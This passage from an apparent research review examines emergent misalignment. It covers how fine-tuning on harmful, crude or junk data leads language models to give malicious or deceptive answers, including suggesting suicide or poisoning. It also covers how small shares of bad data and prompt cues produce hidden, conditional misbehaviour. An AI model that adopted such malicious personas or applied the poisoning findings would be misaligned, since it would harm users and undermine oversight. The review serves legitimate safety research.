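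The subject of the pages also made some difference. In Gemma 3, pairs written from random pages gave 3.96%, compared with 10.42% for pages about villains and domination, so the choice of pages accounts for more than half of the higher figure. In Gemma 2 it accounts for less than half, with 3.75% for random pages and 6.25% for the chosen ones. Pooling both models and two learning rates, Vetter and colleagues found that the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with the chosen pages (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51). They caution that this interval is too narrow because the answers come from only eight questions and they trained each model with a single random seed.

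### How firm the contrast is

The low rates for human text partly reflect how the rate is calculated. An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so a model that mostly produces incoherent answers has few chances to score. Dividing by the coherent answers alone gives a different picture:

| Training data | Gemma 2, coherent answers only | Gemma 3, coherent answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up pages chosen by feature | 8.6% | 6.7% |
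| Random web pages | 11.1% | 2.7% |
| Model-written pairs from chosen pages | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| Model-written pairs from random pages | 4.1% | 4.3% |

In Gemma 3, the model-written pairs remain clearly worse than the cleaned-up pages. In Gemma 2, the difference disappears, and random web pages are the worst. Random pages have no particular connection with villains, so those answers probably come from a model that is close to breaking down rather than one that has taken on a malicious character.

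Training on the cleaned-up pages at a tenth of the learning rate reduces incoherence, but only from 73% to 46% in Gemma 2 and from 32% to 20% in Gemma 3. It also leaves little misalignment to compare. At that rate, Gemma 3 gave 2.08% misaligned answers after the model-written pairs and 2.50% after the cleaned-up pages. The most useful comparison would be at an intermediate rate, where both models gave 7.08% misaligned answers and less than 8% incoherent ones after the model-written pairs, but there is no result for the cleaned-up pages at that rate. So the evidence that the human text does not cause coherent misalignment is fairly good for Gemma 3 but weak for Gemma 2.

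### Assistant turn and assistant voice

Vetter and colleagues also put the human text in the assistant turn and computed the loss only on that turn, so the models were directly trained to produce those pages as their own replies. At least in Gemma 3, the cleaned-up pages did less damage than the model-written pairs, which suggests that putting dark material in the assistant turn is not enough to explain the harm.

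The model-written pairs also had the *assistant voice*. Suppose a fan page describes how a wicked prince takes the throne by setting his brothers against each other. The cleaned-up version still tells the prince's story, but as the reply to a question about how people gain power. In a model-written version, a user might ask how to get ahead at work, and the assistant might recommend setting colleagues against each other. Training on the story teaches the model that its reply may be a tale about a schemer, while training on the advice teaches it to scheme on the user's behalf.

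But in this example the content has changed along with the voice. The dark story describes bad behaviour, whereas the advice recommends it and is harmful data. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to answer the question directly and keep the page's themes and tone, which allowed such changes.

"Human-written" is also an imprecise label for the cleaned-up pages. Vetter and colleagues chose them by having a model grade question-and-page pairs on a five-point scale, with the top two grades for text that reads like an assistant's answer. They then told GPT-4o-mini to make each page read like an assistant's direct reply while keeping the original voice and style, which are conflicting goals. The assistant-voice explanation predicts the pages' failure if the editor mostly kept the bloggers' voices, but the failure is more surprising if the edited pages already sounded somewhat like an assistant.

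Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the reply format from that of a language model's phrasing, because their model-written pairs both answered questions directly and used the kind of sentences that models tend to write. To separate the two, someone would have to write direct, harmful answers by hand on the same subjects.

Length may also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning and found that both were very sensitive to superficial properties of the data. Most of the apparently rapid recovery vanished when they controlled for the length of the replies. An experiment comparing web pages with short answers needs the same control, as does any evidence that a few good examples repair a misaligned model.

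### Natural human-written data

OpenAI's tests on human-written data help answer the question of phrasing. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code, math, and general questions and answers that people had written for ordinary purposes. Three datasets contained bad work: 6,000 insecure functions from public code, 5,039 poor math solutions, and 1,876 answers that were broken or violated content rules. Others contained good work of the same kinds. GPT-4o wrote suitable requests for code that lacked prompts.

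Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but these appeared alongside incoherent ones, often after only five to ten training steps. When Wang and colleagues excluded models above a threshold of incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Bad data did slightly more damage than good data, but not consistently, and the toxic persona feature was barely active.

The misaligned answers were also milder than those from models trained on synthetic bad advice. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, one model trained on harmless Python functions suggested a polite request, then a sign, and then urinating on the lawn each morning "to assert dominance". Wang and colleagues suspect that this kind of training makes a model's answers garbled and crude, and that some happen to be both nasty and coherent enough to count as misaligned.

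Like the synthetic insecure code that started this line of research, the vulnerable functions were placed in the assistant turn of a fine-tuning set, but only the synthetic code caused clear emergent misalignment. The two datasets differ in more than authorship. Programmers leave vulnerabilities in real code by accident, and a single function may not look dangerous without the surrounding code. The vulnerabilities are easier to see in the synthetic examples, which therefore give stronger evidence about the character of whoever supplied them.

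GPT-4o also rewrote four of the human datasets so lightly that many changes were hard to notice. Training on the rewritten text produced less incoherence and less misalignment, which counts against the idea that a model's phrasing is harmful in itself. Such phrasing seems to let a model learn from the text without losing its fluency, which fits the low incoherence of Vetter's model-written pairs. The cases differ somewhat, because GPT-4o was learning from its own phrasing, while the Gemma models learned from GPT-4o-mini's.

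If this is right, model-written phrasing amplifies the effect of whatever the replies contain. The model stays coherent, so harmful content makes it recognisably malicious, while ordinary content leaves it mostly harmless. Human text would also look safer in these experiments than it is, because a model trained on it breaks down before any malice can show.

Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data, especially from more clearly malicious text. Their version of GPT-4o without safety training did become more misaligned when trained on human data, even benign data. Its misalignment rose to as much as three times the starting level while it remained coherent. Most of the extra misaligned answers were of the few kinds it already gave, so the training seems to have strengthened existing faults without creating a broadly malicious assistant.

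Zhang and colleagues report a contrary result using chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired each question with either its most upvoted or its most downvoted answer. Training on either set caused broad misalignment in Qwen models, and the downvoted answers caused more. This is close to the missing experiment, since the text is human-written and answers real questions. But good chemistry answers should not suggest a malicious author, so the misalignment they caused looks more like the general disruption that OpenAI saw. Only the additional misalignment from the downvoted answers could be due to their being bad, and it is hard to say how much of that is real without a cut-off for incoherence.

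### Binding a character to the assistant role

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning binds a persona the model already learned in pretraining to the assistant role, rather than teaching it a new one. On this view, the model has learned about many villains but normally keeps them separate from the assistant. Training on replies in the assistant's voice links one of these characters to the assistant, so the synthetic data act as "an efficient pointer rather than new content". Training on a story about a villain would add to what the model has learned about villains without linking them to the assistant.

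Costa and Vicente use "assistant-persona reweighting" for the idea that harmful fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona. The binding hypothesis is more specific because it also predicts when that strengthening should be dangerous. It fits well with Vetter's finding that training on raw pages usually strengthened the targeted feature without producing a coherent malicious assistant, so a stronger feature alone doesn't seem to be enough.

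Other findings fit this explanation less well. In the models trained on bad advice, features for assistant identity became weaker, while features for roleplay, where a model steps out of its assistant role, became stronger. In Llama, strengthening a single feature for claims about being an assistant reduced misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67% after training on bad medical advice. So the model may answer as a villain in the assistant's turn without coming to represent the assistant itself as a villain. Either change would produce the same bad answers, but the two might need different fixes.

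Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested binding more directly, though with a good character. They pretrained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In about a tenth of the documents, they inserted short first-person comments in which an invented persona judged the text by a written set of values. They put a special marker before each comment and later reused it for the assistant turn. They then fine-tuned the models on 300,000 conversations, with replies either in that persona's manner or in the usual style.

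Replies in the persona's manner could improve any model, so the researchers measured the extra gain for the one that had met the persona in pretraining:

extra gain = (P₁ − P₀) − (V₁ − V₀)

Here P is the alignment score of the model pretrained with the persona, and V is the score of an ordinary model. The subscript 1 means replies in the persona's style, and 0 means ordinary replies. On moral dilemmas facing an AI, the extra gain was clearly positive, and the pretrained values appeared only when the replies matched the persona. Using the same marker for the assistant turn made little difference.

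This supports the distinction between turn and voice. A shared way of speaking connected the assistant with the pretrained character, but a shared label for the slot did not. The fine-tuning replies also stated the persona's values, so they matched it in content as well as style.

A further test shows that the persona's values carried over from pretraining. Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the written values. The model whose pretraining data included the persona still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited them. In smaller models, third-person comments hardly improved scores on a test of following the written values, compared with no comments, which is some evidence that voice matters in pretraining documents too.

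These results come from a persona that the researchers built to be easy to adopt, and nobody has run the experiment with a malicious one. *Alignment Pretraining* found that harmful fine-tuning misaligned models whatever their pretraining data contained about AI. This doesn't refute binding, because even the paper's filtered corpus kept ordinary human villains. Removing villains from a pretraining corpus, or adding more, would test whether fine-tuning needs an existing character to bind, but Vetter and colleagues could not afford that experiment.

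### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful training spreads to a new prompt when the model already represents that prompt much as it represents the training prompts. Their explanation doesn't involve characters.

They measured this before any harmful fine-tuning. If a is the model's activation at the end of a test prompt and μ is the average activation over the training prompts, the distance is

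d = 1 − cos(a, μ)

A prompt that points in the same direction as the training average has a distance of 0, and one at right angles to it has a distance of 1. After fine-tuning, the researchers had a judge score answers to 822 real user prompts for "evilness" on a scale of 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

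The figure overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances and reported the correlation from the layer of each model where it was strongest. Zhang and colleagues used a different measure based on activations and predicted roughly 20 to 50% of the variation between individual questions.

The same group also tested the effect of the training data's format. They recast bad medical advice as code, with a function that outputs the false rule about who may donate blood. They did the same with a dataset of odd aesthetic preferences, and turned insecure code into programming advice. In every case, the code version caused less misalignment than the advice version, by 52.5% on average.

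Similarity explains this drop well, because the standard test questions are open-ended and ask for opinions and advice, so they resemble advice data more than code. A model trained on code might then be misaligned mainly on prompts that look like coding tasks. This would agree with what Dubiński and colleagues found when they asked repaired insecure-code models to answer in a code-like format.

But recasting also changes the voice. In one of the published examples, the original reply contains a faulty check on web addresses. In the advice version, the assistant defends the fault and dismisses the fix as "unnecessary fussiness". That reveals much more about the assistant's character than the faulty code alone, so the persona account predicts the same drop.

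Two further results are harder to explain with a simple persona account. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment from each fine-tuned model. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing that model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. If all harmful datasets strengthened one evil character in the same way, the directions should have been interchangeable.

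They also compared fine-tuned models with models they had simply told to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but only −0.08 with the evil instruction. So fine-tuning doesn't act like an instruction to be evil everywhere. The persona account can explain this if the bad character takes over more readily in situations like those where the model learned it, but that is the main idea of the similarity account.

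Similarity, at least as Li, Dai and colleagues measured it, can't replace assistant voice as the explanation, because their main distance measure uses only the prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote correct and incorrect replies to the same questions, so both datasets are the same distance from any test prompt, yet only the incorrect replies cause misalignment. The replies determine what the model learns, and the distance helps predict where the model will apply it.

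The distance also hardly predicted the large changes in evilness that occurred when the researchers paraphrased the test questions or added random tokens to them. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores predicted these changes better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75.

A broader version of the similarity account could compare replies as well as prompts. Model-written answers resemble what an assistant would normally say, so a change learned from them should carry over to its other answers. A fan page about a wicked prince is much less similar to those answers, and training on it mainly teaches the model to write fan pages. Similarity in this sense is largely the same thing as assistant voice, and under both accounts, plain forum threads should have little effect on the assistant.

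The accounts differ on Vetter's data. The cleaned-up pages followed ordinary user questions, so prompt similarity alone gives no obvious reason for them to be less harmful than the model-written pairs. Measuring how far each set of questions is from the test questions would take little work and would show whether the prompts explain any of the difference.

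## Swearing assistants and social-media text

The 4chan experiment used rude text early in training, whereas most of the fine-tuning sets that cause emergent misalignment are polite, so it is unclear whether rude text would also do damage late in training. A few experiments bear on this. They fine-tune finished assistants on crude answers or train them on social-media posts, varying the wording or quality of the text. Most of the resulting damage doesn't look like malice.

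### The same facts with swearing

In 2025 a researcher who posts as megasilverfist tested whether a change of style alone could misalign a model. Swearing suited the test because assistants strongly avoid it. Several well-known models did not swear even when megasilverfist asked them to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an experiment that started with ordinary answers to requests for information about random Wikipedia topics. A language model rewrote each answer with frequent swearing, under instructions to keep the facts and stay helpful. Two models then reviewed the rewrites and rejected any that insulted the reader, disparaged a people or place, or added speculation. About 2,000 passed. Megasilverfist fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these and another on the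 original clean answers.

This comparison tests wording almost in isolation, since the two copies hardly differ in subjects, facts, training stage or request-and-reply format. The swearing answers made up the whole dataset and appeared in the assistant turn. They were milder than 4chan posts, though, because the reviewers had removed the hostility.

The fine-tuned model's behaviour changed radically, but the usual judge model rated it as worse than it was. The fine-tuned model offered a bored user a foul-mouthed account of the Svalbard seed vault, an Arctic store of crop seeds, and the judge gave this answer 10 out of 100 for alignment. Megasilverfist switched to another judge model, told it to rate content and not tone, and checked it on 500 rows of clean and profane training data. The bias against profanity shrank but did not disappear.

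Megasilverfist then read the 75 answers that the revised judge had rated worst. Ten were clearly malicious, two were selfish but not malicious, and the other 63 were neither. The comparison model gave no malicious answers. So the swearing data caused some malice, but much less than the automatic scores suggested. The count is rough because one reader, who knew which model had written the answers, classified them all, and relatives checked ten of the verdicts.

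### A character who swears a lot

The answers suited a person who swears a lot, and they persuaded megasilverfist that the model had not become a villain. The model told one bored user to stop whining and say what was wrong so that it could help. When offered a wish, it asked for the FBI's file on the Doors. In the role of world ruler, it often proposed far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage and extreme redistribution of wealth, and defended them by citing the good they would do. Even a menacing answer, in which the model asked for help finding a woman who had left, sounded like an unpleasant man rather than the "cartoonishly evil" characters of other experiments.

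The persona account predicts this. A malicious character might swear, but would be unlikely to give 2,000 accurate and helpful answers, so a crude but well-meaning character fits the data better. The model also insulted users, although the reviewers had kept insults to the reader out of the training data. It seems to have picked up other habits of people who swear.

However, megasilverfist settled on this reading after seeing the answers, and almost any answer full of swearing would fit it. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning may only have made swear words more likely, and once one appears, the model continues as such texts usually do. Megasilverfist proposed testing this by having the original model continue the answers from the first swear word. Released models also gave misaligned answers when told to swear, without any fine-tuning, which is compatible with both explanations.

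A follow-up, *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, compared activation directions from models trained on profanity, malicious code and several kinds of bad advice. Megasilverfist reports that the directions form at least two distinct clusters. This is only weak evidence for a different character, since other researchers found almost unrelated directions for bad medical advice and insecure code, which are both harmful data. Most of the follow-up's datasets also had only one training run.

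Abusive training data had a worse outcome in an example from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues used a helpful-only GPT-4o that had learned to give cruel insults on request, along with instructions for self-harm and crimes. It then sometimes produced lists of insults that nobody had asked for, and it also suggested suicide. Its training mixed toxic text with harmful data, so the insults may not be the only cause.

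### Can a judge tell rudeness from malice?

Of the 75 worst-rated answers, 10 were clearly malicious. Counting all 75 as misaligned would inflate the model's misalignment rate, but the same error wouldn't affect the rate for a polite model trained on bad advice. Comparing the two models' rates would therefore make toxic text look more dangerous than it is.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found more generally that superficial features of an answer can sway language models that judge safety, although length had little effect. Domingues and colleagues average the scores of two judges from different developers to reduce the quirks of either, but if both judges have learned that assistants don't swear, the average will have that bias too.

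Their separate grades for each kind of misbehaviour are more useful here than the single misalignment rate, which can't show whether a model has merely become foul-mouthed. Such a model should score worse on abusive content but not on deception or dangerous advice. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, where 1 is the largest possible deterioration.

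Incoherence is another source of error. One of Wang and colleagues' models, fine-tuned on harmless Python functions, generated advice for a user with a burning pan of oil. It advised against using water and recommended covering the pan with a damp towel, but then suggested flour, which can catch fire. A judge may reasonably mark the answer down because following it could injure someone, but it reads as confused rather than malicious. The coherence threshold removes only answers garbled enough for the judge to notice.

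Megasilverfist planned to give several judges the same content in different styles and compare their scores with human ratings, which would measure the bias directly.

### Correct answers about excrement

In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Jonathan Bostock (2025) used 200 short exchanges, written by Claude 4 Sonnet, in which the assistant gives correct answers with a scatological theme but no crude wording. For example, when asked how a farmer might improve crop yields, the assistant suggests spreading manure. A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in the set.

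Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, using three passes through these examples, then asked it the eight standard questions 200 times each. The fine-tuned model rarely gave harmful answers, but it did so much more often than the original model. Some answers expressed a wish to hack into government systems or encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products, which can release chlorine gas. A control model, fine-tuned on normal answers to the same questions, gave fewer harmful answers. *Position* later reported the 4.5% rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that megasilverfist had taught to swear, after scatological training.

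These answers are true, as were the swearing ones, so neither result fits Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' explanation that misalignment comes from training a model against its beliefs. Commenters on Bostock's post offered other explanations, and the main one was again about personas. One commenter argued that a model has read so many chatbot transcripts in pretraining that it can tell these replies don't come from a normal assistant. On this account, fine-tuning doesn't discard the assistant persona, because post-training has made it very probable. Instead, the model learns to write as the misbehaving version of a chatbot that people like to elicit with jailbreaks, which is a smaller change and explains the fine-tuning data well enough. Another commenter argued more simply that someone who answers "dog poo" when asked what is on the pavement is more likely than average to misbehave elsewhere.

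Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, pointed out that fine-tuning on benign data can produce a misalignment rate of 1 to 2%. The control, fine-tuned on normal answers, only partly addresses this problem, because the scatological answers changed the model more. Their loss per token started at about 6 and the control's at about 3, and both ended near 1. So the original model gave a typical token of the scatological answers a probability of about 0.25%, compared with 5% for the normal ones. Perhaps fine-tuning on any equally improbable answers would have done similar damage.

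One commenter's variation is evidence against this. It kept the same questions but had the assistant answer in mystical language, such as saying that a litter box and the person who provides it are "undivided awareness". The loss started even higher, at around 7, yet the model became less misaligned than Bostock's. So surprise alone probably isn't enough to cause misalignment, and what the answers suggest about their author seems to matter. But these were quick, informal experiments on one small model, and the difference could be partly chance.

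Other commenters suggested that the model represents crudeness and harmfulness in overlapping ways. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues develop a similar idea mathematically. They argue that fine-tuning that strengthens one feature also strengthens harmful features in proportion to their similarity to it. Li and colleagues used the same kind of overlap to explain why models pretrained on clean text are hard to steer. If both accounts are right, pretraining on some toxic text should separate rudeness from malice, and teaching such a model to swear should cause less malice than teaching a cleanly pretrained one. The 4chan models would be suitable for testing this.

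### Continued pretraining on tweets

Social-media posts can be used to test the effect of late exposure to text that isn't written as an assistant's answers to a user. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four finished assistants on posts from Twitter (now X), then briefly instruction-tuned each model on 5,000 examples.

They defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, a junk tweet had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini labelled tweets as junk if they had superficial topics, exaggerated claims or clickbait wording. Its labels matched those of human readers 76% of the time. Neither definition selects for abuse, so "junk" here does not mean toxic text.

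Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on five mixtures of junk and control tweets. The sets that defined junk by engagement had about 1.2 million tokens. The next table gives the model's results after training on those sets. Higher scores are better in the first two rows and worse in the others.

| Test | No tweets | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
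| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |

Reasoning declined steadily as the share of junk in the training data rose. In over 70% of failures, the model answered without any reasoning, and this rose to 84% for the model trained only on junk. Training on short posts seems to have taught the models to answer briefly even when a question needed several steps.

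The safety results don't show malice either. The test measures whether a model follows harmful instructions, and Betley and colleagues found that models can do so without becoming malicious towards ordinary users. Most of the increase in risk came from the length of the tweets. When Xing and colleagues selected by length alone, the risk score was 89.8 after short tweets and 61.2 after long ones, the same as without tweets. Selecting by popularity alone gave 71.2 and 64.8. With the content-based definition, junk tweets (84.4) were hardly worse than good ones (83.8), and both were far above the starting level.

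The psychopathy score, from a multiple-choice test of what the model would do in everyday situations, is the result most likely to reflect a change of character. But training on control tweets produced about half of the total rise, and the score didn't increase consistently with the proportion of junk. When junk was defined by content, the score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% and 46.1 with 100%. These figures make it hard to attribute the score to anything bad in the tweets, and Xing and colleagues did not ask the open questions that reveal emergent misalignment.

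Later training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the all-junk model's instruction tuning to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The model still scored 17.3 points worse than the original on reasoning, 9 points worse on long-text tasks and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. Further pretraining on clean web text helped less. By contrast, a small set of good examples had repaired OpenAI's insecure-code model on the standard questions. But Xing and colleagues used general instruction data that was not designed to teach refusals or long chains of reasoning, so more targeted data might have done better.

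This experiment varies the share and kind of junk, but the junk is always plain documents added late in training. The models had already learned to refuse requests before they were trained on the tweets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training stage from the effect of coming after safety training. The damage from control tweets suggests that the order matters, since almost any further training can weaken what models learned in post-training.

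### Reddit, Moltbook and 4chan

Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, did ask the open questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a forum resembling Reddit where AI agents write nearly everything, and separately on the same number of Reddit posts. They trained at three intensities, with higher intensity meaning more passes through the data and larger changes to the model. A judge scored alignment and coherence out of 100, and they measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

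| Training | Truthfulness | Alignment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 93.1 ± 3.7 | 99.4 ± 1.2 |
| Moltbook, light | 23.1 | 90.6 ± 3.9 | 96.9 ± 2.6 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2 | 80.0 ± 15.3 | 88.8 ± 11.4 |
| Moltbook, heavy | 18.7 | 92.5 ± 6.6 | 94.4 ± 4.3 |
| Reddit, light | 20.9 | 92.5 ± 4.1 | 98.8 ± 1.6 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3 | 75.0 ± 16.8 | 89.4 ± 21.5 |
| Reddit, heavy | 21.4 | 86.9 ± 2.6 | 90.0 ± 11.4 |

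Truthfulness fell sharply in every case. Brach and colleagues see a risk of emergent misalignment from both forums, but their evidence is thin. The lowest alignment scores have very wide margins of error and occur at medium intensity, where coherence is also lowest. The scores are also averages, so a 75 could mean that a quarter of the answers were terrible or that most were slightly worse. The pattern looks more like the disruption Wang and colleagues saw with human-written data than like a malicious assistant.

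Moltbook posts are mostly neutral or cheerful, and anger was the main emotion in only 63 of them. If rudeness had caused the damage, the human posts should have been clearly more harmful, but they weren't. However, Brach and colleagues did not measure how toxic the Reddit sample was, and they had removed posts containing slurs from the Moltbook data.

The main evidence on scraped answers from question-and-answer forums is still the Stack Exchange experiment by Zhang and colleagues, and the main evidence on ordinary web pages is the work of Vetter and colleagues. Evidence about 4chan posts in late training is much weaker. The model card for *Assistant Pepe 70B*, a hobbyist version of Llama, links the model's performance to 4chan data. It reports a score above 35 on a benchmark's intelligence measure, against 31.37 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and "next to no censorship whatsoever". The higher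 score is evidence against a general loss of ability like the one Xing and colleagues found with tweets. But a model can be willing to answer anything without being malicious, and the benchmark scores don't measure how it treats a user who asks an innocent question.

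## How much bad data it takes

A small amount of harmful fine-tuning data does more damage than a far larger amount of toxic pretraining text. In the 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues trained every model on about 20.1 billion tokens of clean web text. When 4chan posts make up 10% of the total, roughly the share at which detoxification worked best, the clean text is the other 90%:

total = 20.1 / 0.9 ≈ 22.3 billion tokens

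4chan posts = 22.3 − 20.1 ≈ 2.2 billion tokens

A typical harmful fine-tuning set has 6,000 examples. At 250 tokens each, they come to 1.5 million tokens, about 1,500 times less.

Fine-tuning can do damage with even less data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice from Wang and colleagues' collection. About 45% of the model's answers to 44 test questions were then misaligned. A random 5% of the examples, 295 replies of around 50 words each (about 20,000 tokens in total), did as much damage as the whole set.

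The share of bad data in the training set might explain why fine-tuning is more dangerous, since the total amount can't. Several groups have tested this by mixing good examples into harmful fine-tuning sets, which changes the share but not the training stage or the request-and-reply format.

### Mixing good and bad answers

Wang and colleagues fixed the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied how many of the replies were bad. With insecure code, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the replies were bad. With subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough. They warn that 25% is not a lower bound, since deliberate data poisoning has changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data.

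It took less bad data to change the model's internal activations than to change its behaviour. When 5% of the code or health replies were bad, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Perhaps training had moved the model towards the bad character, but not far enough to affect its answers to the test questions. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such features as an early warning.

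In a set of 6,000 examples, five per cent is 300 bad ones. Mixed with 5,700 good examples, they had no visible effect on GPT-4o, although almost the same number misaligned OLMo 3 7B when used alone. The comparison is rough because the models, subjects and graders differ, but it favours the explanation that the share of bad examples matters, with good examples seeming to counteract the bad ones.

The thresholds are uncertain. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, varying the share of incorrect ones from 10% to 90%. In finance, health and law they saw a noticeable effect on moral alignment only above 75% incorrect data, and in coding they saw none. (In their discussion, they also claim a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers at 10 to 25% incorrect data, which contradicts their results section.) They tested at temperature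 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. A model that would give a malicious answer in one random sample out of ten could easily pass such a test, which may be why their threshold for health advice is so much higher than Wang's.

Other measures give much lower thresholds. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical answers into ordinary instruction data and tested whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In one test, a model that knows a product contains harmful substances has to talk to a customer about it. With 1% bad answers, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% from its original level, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell by only 8%. A second benchmark measured how often a model deceives after working out the truth in its reasoning.

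| Bad medical answers | Deception rate, Llama-3.1-8B | Deception rate, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | Not reported | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | Not reported |
| 50% | 26.7% | Not reported |

Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs about 30% bad data to become clearly deceptive and Qwen only 2%. Qwen's rate of deception rises steadily with the share of bad data, but Llama's peaks at 30% and is back near its starting level at 50%, so the peak could be noise. Most scores on one part of the benchmark are multiples of 6.25 points, which suggests that part has only 16 questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise finds that 1 to 5% bad data causes substantial dishonesty. It adds that reducing the amount of harmful data lowers the severity in proportion, though Hu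 and colleagues' Llama results don't appear to fit that pattern.

### Share within a context

It also matters whether the good examples answer the same kind of request as the bad ones. Suppose that in some context a fraction s of the training replies are bad, and that the model gives a bad reply there with probability p. If there are only two possible replies, the average loss is

L(p) = − s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

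and it is lowest when p = s. A model that fits its training data perfectly will therefore misbehave in each context as often as the data did, provided it can tell the contexts apart.

In Wang's code mixtures, the request didn't indicate whether the reply would be bad, because secure and insecure replies answered the same kind of programming request. If 25% of the replies were bad overall, 25% were bad for any request the model might get. If insecure code is instead mixed with friendly conversation, all the replies to programming requests are bad (s = 1) and none of the conversational replies are (s = 0). The good examples then don't contradict the bad ones, and mainly show the model that the bad behaviour doesn't extend to conversation.

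As this reasoning predicts, Dubiński and colleagues found broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the bad training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

One of their datasets consisted of recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and the rest were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes, then asked the eight standard questions and maritime versions of them. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored or wanted to make a quick buck. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

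The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any share of poisonous recipes, but an appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several such questions with only 10% poisonous recipes. With 30%, it gave misaligned answers to more of them.

### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

In their larger experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure-code dataset with helpful replies to everyday requests. They asked the standard questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless and doesn't affect an ordinary GPT-4o's alignment, but it makes the prompt look a little like the training data.

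| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time in the original experiment. Replacing a tenth of the code with good conversations brought that rate close to zero. With the coding cue, however, more than 20% of answers were misaligned even when 80% of the data was good, and some misalignment remained when only 5% was insecure code. Also at 5%, Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise while their test found no misalignment, although they had mixed the insecure code with secure code instead of conversations.

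With the cue present, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's misalignment rate by less than three percentage points. We would expect this from the calculation above, since every programming reply was bad in both mixtures. But the calculation doesn't explain why, when a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, misalignment was sometimes more common at intermediate shares than at high ones. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the pattern held.

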